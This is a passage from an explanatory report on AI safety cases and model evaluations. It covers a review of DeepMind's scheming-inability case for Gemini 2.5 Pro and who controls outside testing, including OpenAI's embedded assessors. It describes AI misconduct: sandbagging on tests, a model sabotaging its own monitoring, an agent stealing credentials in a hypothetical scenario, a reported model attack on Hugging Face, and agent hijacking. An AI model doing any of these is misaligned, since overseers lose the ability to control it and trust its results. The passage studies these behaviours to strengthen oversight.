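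They differ more on what a developer may leave unresolved. Goodenough and colleagues allow engineers to stop at 4|6 and record the two remaining doubts, so that others can decide whether those doubts deserve more work. Barrett and colleagues consider a safety case incomplete until someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each remaining doubt.

### DeepMind's two-branch argument

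In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was then deploying. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). According to Barrett and colleagues, the argument has two branches.

In one branch of the safety case, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. It would need to be as good at evading oversight as the most skilled humans, which DeepMind calls top human-level stealth. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows relevant facts about itself and its deployment and can use them. DeepMind supported this claim with published research and its own threat modelling.

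The other branch concerns what the model can do. DeepMind claimed, on the basis of proxy tasks, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth or sufficient situational awareness. If *H* is the ability to cause severe harm, *S* is stealth at the required level and *A* is situational awareness, the argument is:

$$H \rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lnot H$$

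The logic is valid, because a model that lacks one necessary ability can't cause the harm however good it is at the other. DeepMind could therefore be wrong about one ability and still reach the right conclusion. If DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacked each ability, and errors in the two judgments were independent, it could be 96% sure that the model lacked at least one.

But the mistakes probably aren't independent. Sandbagging or poor elicitation could hide both abilities at once, and a 10% chance that this had happened would cap DeepMind's confidence at 90%.

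The requirement for top human-level stealth depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues find that this comparison assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that AI agents will receive at least as much oversight as people do, and that they resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

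### How the review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

To counter the confirmation bias of the safety case's writers, the reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then examined its scope, modelled the system it covered, looked for routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote arguments against the conclusion. Two of them also checked every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The review produced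 a list of 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised.

Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find these problems. Bloomfield co-authored both the method and the review, so this is not an independent endorsement. The reviewers acknowledge that they noticed many of the problems on their first reading, a week after studying the method, and that the more experienced members spotted more of them. Without a comparison team, nobody can tell how much the method added to careful reading by experts.

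Some of the problems were in the claim itself. The headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", although most of the paper was only about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses of over $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

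The claim covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But the argument depends on a model lacking situational awareness, and a developer is likely to be working to increase that ability because it makes a product more useful.

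It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, under which the lack of a detailed hazard log and of a numerical limit on risk is a serious omission. That omission would matter much less in a research paper that proposed a new way to argue for safety.

### Whether the counterexamples refute the premise

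DeepMind's safety case includes the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues offer two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

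Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the minimum for severe harm, so it isn't a counterexample under their definition. CrowdStrike's failure was large enough, and it refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm.

However, an argument about scheming requires only the narrower premise that ordinary oversight would stop people who were trying to cause severe harm unless they were exceptionally good at hiding it. As the reviewers note, the CrowdStrike failure was an accident. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a saboteur has to hide a plan from colleagues and deceive them if they ask questions. The accident weakens the narrower premise, because it shows that a single faulty update can get past a company's checks and do enormous damage, so a saboteur with the right access might not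 need to deceive many people. But it doesn't refute the premise, because it doesn't show how much skill the deception would take.

The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader concealed huge unauthorised positions. This is a better test because the concealment was deliberate, but they don't examine how skilled it was. DeepMind doesn't define "top human-level stealth", so it is hard to settle whether the trader had it. Without a definition, DeepMind could reply that anyone who succeeds in sabotaging a company must have been one of the most skilled, and then no case could ever count against the premise.

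The argument could still hold even if the premise were false. If a model needed situational awareness but not exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, DeepMind could drop the claim about stealth and argue only that the model lacks situational awareness. The conclusion would be less certain because it would depend entirely on the situational-awareness tests, whereas the original argument works if DeepMind is right about either ability.

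The reviewers' more important objection is that a model may get both abilities partly from the system around it. Prompts, stored memories and documents can reveal where it is and who is monitoring it. Software that links many small actions can produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious. This objection applies directly to scheming, because the model would still be pursuing its own aims but would need less ability than DeepMind assumed. Barrett and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't demonstrate it. DeepMind could investigate by testing the whole system instead of mainly the model.

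If either ability alone might be enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, as the reviewers recommend. If DeepMind were 80% confident that the model lacks each ability, and errors in the two judgments were independent, it could be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one but only 64% confident that it lacks both.

Even that would not cover harms that require neither ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in a supposedly isolated environment that mistakenly has unrestricted internet access and powerful credentials. The agent collects passwords, sends them outside the company and establishes itself on an external system. Stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but aren't necessary. This scenario counts against DeepMind's broad headline claim, but less against the claim about scheming, because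 the harm depends on an employee's mistake and not on the model's ability to evade working controls.

### How strongly the tests support the claims

Barrett and colleagues used the Assurance 2.0 comparison to give the evidence on each claim one of five grades, ranging from strong support for the claim to evidence against it.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the ability that real scheming requires | Moderate |
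| The model does worse on them than humans | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence is better for the narrow claims about DeepMind's tasks than for the broad claims about what the model could do when deployed. The reviewers consider two of the five stealth tests informative. One requires the model to do something subversive and then remove the traces, and the other requires it to express forbidden content without an active monitor detecting it. Failure on a third, which involves breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, could just as easily result from poor planning.

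The remaining two stealth tests provide little evidence about stealth, because speed, persuasion or weak oversight could explain their results. In one, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers are inconsistent about both tests, treating them in the detailed assessment as weak evidence that doesn't isolate stealth, but elsewhere as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

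DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine are variations on a single problem, in which the model must realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The others involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. Most of the tests each take place within a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up in a model's memory over many sessions.

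Barrett and colleagues object that a model with some situational awareness could still fail these tests because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. This matters less while the weakness lasts, because such a model would also struggle to carry out a harmful plan. But better scaffolds can quickly make up for these weaknesses, and the model might then use awareness it already had when it was tested. In that case, DeepMind would have been right about what the model could do at the time, but wrong to attribute its failures to a lack of situational awareness.

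The reviewers didn't publish numerical likelihoods, because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. They found that grading helped them look at the evidence from different angles, but said its results "were not directly useful". The grades are best read as the considered opinions of two reviewers, who explain their reasons in enough detail for others to challenge them.

### The three counter-cases

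The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against important parts of a safety case. They tried to show that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, not that the model would cause it.

One counter-case argues that the tests can't establish that the model lacks the two abilities. It combines six objections, any one of which would be enough if it were strong enough. The objection about sandbagging is especially awkward for DeepMind because a model with even modest situational awareness could be able to underperform on a test for it, and could have a reason to. When DeepMind took the model's failures at face value, it assumed that the model lacked situational awareness, which is what the tests were supposed to show. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but had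 done nothing to guard against it.

Another objection in this counter-case, familiar from aviation, is that testing alone can't demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. This is a good reason not to rely on capability tests as the only protection against severe harm. But it applies to any set of behavioural tests, however well designed, so it doesn't help a developer choose a better set.

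The counter-case about human oversight is an objection to the comparison with employees. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut it down. AI agents can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time. Reviewers may also become tired or too trusting. If the model helps to write the software that monitors it or its successors, it could sabotage that oversight. This counter-case is the most damaging because DeepMind's requirement for top human-level stealth makes sense only if the oversight is good.

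The last counter-case is that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. A developer may change the model after testing it, and the test software may contain faults. The company may weaken its oversight under commercial pressure, or its staff may lack the necessary skills. As an example of inadequate skills, the reviewers cite DeepMind's admission that its human comparison scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt". That seems unfair, since a competent researcher would also report that the data were weak. The wider argument is sound, but it applies to every developer and doesn't show that DeepMind's organisation was deficient.

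### Concessions and DeepMind's response

Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing its safety case and releasing its tests. They find the argument more explicit than most public justifications for deploying leading models, and attribute its gaps to "the current state of the field". Some of the documents they wanted may exist but be unpublished. They also recognise that public criticism could discourage other developers from publishing their safety cases, and companies that publish nothing would then escape this scrutiny.

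The published review does not include any comments DeepMind made on the draft. DeepMind had anticipated half of the 20 defeaters. It had acknowledged, among other things, that a model might have superhuman coding skills that let it cause harm without triggering oversight, that economic pressure might weaken oversight, that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that the human comparison scores came from only a few people. It considered these doubts important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

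The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk from these doubts nor explained why it was acceptable. This is a fair criticism of a safety case used to decide on deployment. But judging a safety case simply by its number of open defeaters would penalize DeepMind for its honesty, because a developer that disclosed no doubts would appear to have none. DeepMind's ten admissions gave the reviewers specific problems to examine, which is more useful to an outsider than an argument with no apparent weaknesses.

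### Why a list of defeaters is never complete

Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody can identify every defeater, just as nobody can foresee every hazard. In their keypad example, one defeater is that the engineers haven't thought of all the relevant design errors. Fixing the errors they have thought of doesn't eliminate that defeater. A perfect score therefore means only that no identified defeater remains. If DeepMind had eliminated all ten defeaters it identified, it would have scored 10|10 even though the reviewers found ten more.

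The reviewers' list was also incomplete. When they reread their initial notes at the end of the project, they found several significant points they hadn't pursued. For example, DeepMind had treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, but a model might be able to do it only partly.

In practice, engineers stop looking for doubts when they judge that no further ones are credible. Both approaches rely on this judgment, and people with similar training may dismiss the same possibilities. Many developers might have dismissed the possibility that OpenAI's models would attack Hugging Face, as they did.

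Developers could at least estimate how many defeaters they have missed. Suppose two teams list defeaters separately, and one finds 12 and the other 15, with 9 on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every defeater was equally easy to find, there would be about 12 × 15 / 9 = 20 in total. Together the teams have found 18, so about two would be missing. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, from how many animals they catch twice.

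The DeepMind review can't provide such an estimate, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's defeaters before listing their own. Even with separate teams, the estimate would probably be too low, since the teams would often miss the same doubts.

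## Developer-commissioned and adversarial evaluations

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, and they chose how to do so. In most of the tests that developers cite before a release, by contrast, the developer either runs the test or sets the terms for the outsiders who do. Both kinds of test can find that the model failed the task, but how much that finding proves depends on who controlled the test.

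### Who controls the test

A developer-commissioned evaluation is one that the developer runs, or that outsiders run on the developer's terms. In an adversarial evaluation, the testers try to refute the safety claim and choose their own questions and methods. Most real tests fall between the two, depending on who chooses the question, who sets the testers' access and time, who decides when to stop, who pays, and who controls publication.

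| Arrangement | Question | Access and time | Stopping | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted testers | Testers, within an agreed area | Developer | Usually the release date | Developer, unless the testers decline | Testers, if the developer approves |
| Government institutes | Institute, by agreement | Developer, by agreement | Institute, while its access lasts | Taxpayers | Institute, within the agreement |
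| Embedded assessors (outsiders who work inside the company) | Negotiated | Developer, though assessors can ask for more | End of a fixed term | Varies | Assessors, subject to redactions |
| Researchers without permission | Researchers | Whatever the public gets, for as long as they like | Researchers | Their own funders | Researchers |

Who controls the evaluation and its results matters more than how hard the testers attack the model. A developer's own red team may try as hard as any critic, but the developer can end the exercise and keep the results private.

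Government institutes have their own funding and can choose which dangers to study, so they are closer to the adversarial end than contracted testers are. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart as voluntary. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings could therefore stop giving it early access.

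In the summer of 2025, rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company chose its questions and had a commercial reason to find faults. But the models were already public, so the results came too late to inform the decision to release them.

### How each term changes a negative result

Whoever chooses which capabilities to test determines what a negative result can cover. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its contracted work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, the areas included cyberattacks, scheming and planning laboratory work. Negative results in those areas are no evidence about untested areas, and the public rarely learns which tests outsiders proposed and the developer turned down.

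Testers' access to a model determines which explanations of a low score they can rule out. OpenAI gave the organisations testing GPT-5's cyber and biology capabilities versions with and without safeguards, so they could tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Researchers with ordinary accounts don't have either kind of access.

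The timing of access also matters, because outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for scheming and has an interest in selling deeper assessments, but its argument is sound. A clean result on the final version shows little about what earlier versions could have done inside the company that built them.

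Testers also need time to improve their prompts and tools. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before release but received four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. The missing days would probably have been more useful than the ones SecureBio had, because testers spend the first few days getting the model to run properly and can improve their methods only after that.

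A release date is a poor reason to stop testing, since it is unrelated to what the testers have found. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, OpenAI could have truthfully reported that the testers found no usable attack.

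Payment can influence testers even when it doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on what they find. A tester may still want another contract or early access to the next model. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. But according to NPR, it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work there.

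When a developer controls publication, readers can infer less from a clean report because they don't know whether an unfavourable one was withheld. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 make the outputs of unreleased models confidential and require testers to get written approval before publishing their work. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published after such reviews. But a contract that lets a developer correct errors in an unfavourable report may also let it block the report.

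### The same clean result under five arrangements

Suppose testers report that Alder Labs' model, Larch, could not take over a company network. Let *q* be the chance that they would have found the capability if Larch had it, and *s* the chance that an outside reader would have heard about it if they did. Assume that a harmless Larch always gets a clean report, and that when a bad result stays hidden, the reader sees a clean report from some other test. If Larch is dangerous, the reader then sees a clean report with probability 1 − *qs*, so the likelihood ratio is:

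$$\Lambda = 1 - qs$$

The table uses invented values and a reader who starts out thinking that Larch is equally likely to have the capability or not.

| Arrangement | *q* | *s* | Λ | Chance that Larch has the capability, after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Labs' own tests | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 38% |
| Contracted testers with one week | 40% | 80% | 0.68 | 40% |
| Government institute | 70% | 90% | 0.37 | 27% |
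| Embedded assessors with wide access | 85% | 90% | 0.24 | 19% |
| Researchers without permission | 30% | 100% | 0.70 | 41% |

Alder Labs' own tests and the unauthorised researchers' tests are almost equally weak evidence that the model is safe. Alder Labs would probably find the capability but might not disclose it, while the researchers would certainly disclose it but probably wouldn't find it. Because the probabilities of finding and disclosing the capability (*q* and *s*) multiply, better access to the model adds little if the evaluator wouldn't disclose what it found.

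Alder Labs' own managers see every result, so for them *s* is 100% and the same clean test lowers the chance of danger to 17%. A developer can therefore be sincerely and reasonably convinced by evidence that should leave an outsider with a 38% estimate of danger. If the lab could bind itself to publish whatever it found, raising *s* to 95%, the outsider's estimate would fall to 19%, as low as with embedded assessors. But the outsider would have to believe the commitment, which is hard if nobody outside the lab can see the results.

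Testing by many unauthorised researchers may not make up for their limited access, because they would all be using the same public version with the same safeguards, and their failures would probably share a cause. If ten of them tested Larch and failed independently, the chance that it had the capability would fall to about 3%, but it would fall by less if their failures shared a cause. Researchers who find nothing are also less likely to write it up, so a reader can't count the attempts.

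Testers can estimate *q* with a reference model that has the capability. Estimating *s* is harder, but a tester's record helps, because a tester who has published unwelcome findings before is more likely to do so again.

### METR's outside assessments

METR has one of the longest records of testing other companies' models. It tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers about their safety practices, that outside testers had received early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. METR cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores. The scores were therefore useful evidence of what o3 could do, but only weak evidence that it couldn't do more.

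Later that year, METR reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. According to METR (2025), OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions but led to one material edit. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to a request for clearer criteria about its thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers such drafts confidential. The edit was small and METR was able to disclose it, but it removed information about how a developer had responded to criticism, which outsiders have few other ways to learn.

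METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is broader than a capability evaluation. Apollo Research cites it to make the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. The report was also an early use of AEF-1, a standard under which evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest so that readers can judge the terms of the evaluation as well as its findings.

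After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated inside OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Investigators in that position can check what the agents found and report it with some confidence, but they can be much less confident in reporting that something was absent from records no person had read.

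In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the findings led to calls for regulation and to concern that companies were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. This shows that an evaluator can publish an alarming result about a company that gave it inside access. Such a result is also easier to trust than a reassuring one, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has little reason to exaggerate the company's risks.

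### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slowing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their commitment as giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic made the pledge first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

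Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, whose evaluators would have employee-like access. But Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's evaluators could learn a great deal about Anthropic, but readers have reason to wonder how freely they would criticise it.

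On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter setting out what embedded evaluations need to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. The first excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, which seems to exclude Accenture.

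OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and check whether the evidence in its safety cases held up. It also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and the right to request redactions. Delaying publication is reasonable when an assessor finds a way round a safeguard, because the details could help attackers, but it is harder to justify when an assessor finds that the developer's evidence doesn't support its claim.

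### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training. METR is intended to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and to test OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and other misaligned behaviour.

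None of these is mainly a dangerous-capability evaluation. They provide indirect evidence about inability claims because they help show whether a low score is genuine. For example, if Apollo found that training had rewarded models for subverting oversight, a developer would have less reason to dismiss sandbagging as the cause of a low score.

The announcement includes protocols for publication and disclosure periods, disputes, conversations with employees, and conflicts of interest. Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms, which readers can compare with the Forum's conditions.

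| Minimum condition | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent of the developer | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | There are four, each with a different task |
| Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
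| Evaluators have protection against retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee, but lists no protection against lawsuits or loss of funding |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work | OpenAI approves access; Transluce says its own is not "employee-like" |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

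That right to report a refusal is very useful. If an employee tells Apollo about a failed test and OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers won't learn what the employee said, but they will know that something is missing and can give less weight to an otherwise favorable report.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce staff will examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter category is far broader than the Forum's letter would allow, since most of what an embedded assessor learns is non-public.

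The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Outsiders have no other way to learn about these models, and Apollo's main argument for embedded assessment is that severe risks can arise before release. If Transluce reports no problems in the released models, readers won't know whether it found any in the internal model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which helps if the committee acts on them. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

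### The critics' objections and OpenAI's answer

Critics mostly objected that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Limited contact with them therefore makes it harder for an assessor to think of explanations it has missed.

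Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can approve the members of research teams and choose which employees they speak to. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions it describes mostly come from the companies' own announcements.

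OpenAI's control over staff seems the weaker of these complaints. Transluce says OpenAI can screen its people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company would want to do before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. The narrower scope of METR's work matters more. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the selected training run. That gives METR a good deal of freedom, but a clean result would cover only that run.

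Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a reader looking for an independent check should give more weight to the other three.

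OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said these assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

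OpenAI is right that nobody has settled how embedded evaluations should work, and starting with a pilot is sensible. But AEF-1 already existed, as did the Forum's letter, in which the Forum had asked for access comparable to that of senior employees. OpenAI's answer also doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord on AI, a voluntary document that calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks the company may be retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

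### Sponsorship bias in drug trials

In medicine, studies paid for by a company with a stake in the result are more likely to favour its product. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. It found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of independently funded studies reported favourable results, for example, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

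The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Checking the methods therefore wasn't enough to find the bias. A sponsor can run a careful trial against a weak competing drug, just as a developer can run a careful test with a small token budget. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies may choose to fund trials of products that are more likely to work.

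Selective publication can distort the record even more than sponsorship does. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had registered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and the companies published 37 of those. They left 22 of the other 36 unpublished, published 11 in a form that suggested a positive result, and published only 3 as the FDA had judged them. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

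The comparison between AI evaluations and drug trials holds best for selective publication. In both cases, a company benefits when only favourable results appear, and readers can't correct for results they don't know about. But Turner and colleagues could measure the problem only because the FDA had a list of every trial. No equivalent public register exists for dangerous-capability evaluations, so nobody can calculate what share of them the public sees.

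The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials is harder to apply to AI evaluations. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, so a careless trial can hurt it by hiding a real benefit. An AI developer trying to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability can gain from a careless test, because the test may miss a real danger. AI developers therefore have less reason than drug companies to test well, so the bias could be larger.

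A drug company looking for side effects is a closer parallel to a developer testing for dangerous capabilities, because both hope to find nothing. Lundh and colleagues had much less evidence on harms. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so we can't tell from these data whether sponsorship made a difference. Drug trials therefore give a good reason to expect some bias in developer-commissioned tests, but no usable estimate of its size.

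### Access, expertise and the incentive to find faults

Developers can run some tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI said that its fine-tuning of gpt-oss required infrastructure and expertise rarely found outside major AI companies, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. OpenAI changed the fine-tuning in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. An outside team with a smaller budget would probably have produced a lower score, which would have been less reliable evidence that the model was safe.

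Security is another reason for developers to control access. A version of a model without safeguards would be useful to thieves as well as testers, and each additional organisation with access is another place where someone could steal the model or leak its outputs. Embedded assessment reduces this risk because testers work at the developer's site. This is a good reason to test on site, but not to restrict what testers can publish about a developer's weak evidence.

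Adversarial testers have an incentive to find flaws, since breaking a safety claim gets attention and failing to break one may leave them with nothing to publish. A clean result from a determined critic is therefore especially valuable, but readers should check any success the critic reports, as the DeepMind reviewers' mistake over Knight Capital illustrates.

Limited access makes such mistakes more likely. A researcher using a public account can't always tell whether a failure came from the model or from a filter, or whether the developer has changed something since the previous day. The developer may have good evidence against the researcher's conclusion but be unwilling to publish it. An adversarial tester can reduce these problems by releasing transcripts and letting the developer reply before publication, as long as the developer can't veto the result.

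Apollo Research proposes that developers state their safety claims and that embedded assessors try to verify or falsify them and report the results publicly. The assessors would have a commissioned tester's access but could still work adversarially. This works only if the claims cover the important dangers and are specific enough to be falsified. Assessors should therefore be able to report missing claims as well as false ones.

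Evaluators aren't in a strong position to demand such terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies have "all the bargaining power." He said the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

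A legal requirement would make it harder for a developer to replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one, provided someone else chose the evaluator or set its terms. It would do less to relieve the shortage of expertise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted legislation on independent verification, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety as well as AI, expects that qualified evaluators will often have already met the people they assess.

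## Deciding on release when danger cannot be ruled out

Even a well-run outside evaluation usually leaves some doubt about whether a model is dangerous, and the developer still has to decide whether to release it. That decision depends on the burden of proof. If the model is presumed safe until shown to be dangerous, the developer can release it. Under the opposite presumption, the developer has to wait, test further or add safeguards.

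### The burden of proof

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how AI companies justified releases by arguing that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores. For several years, a low score was enough in practice, and anyone who thought it misleading had to explain why. A safety case reverses this burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

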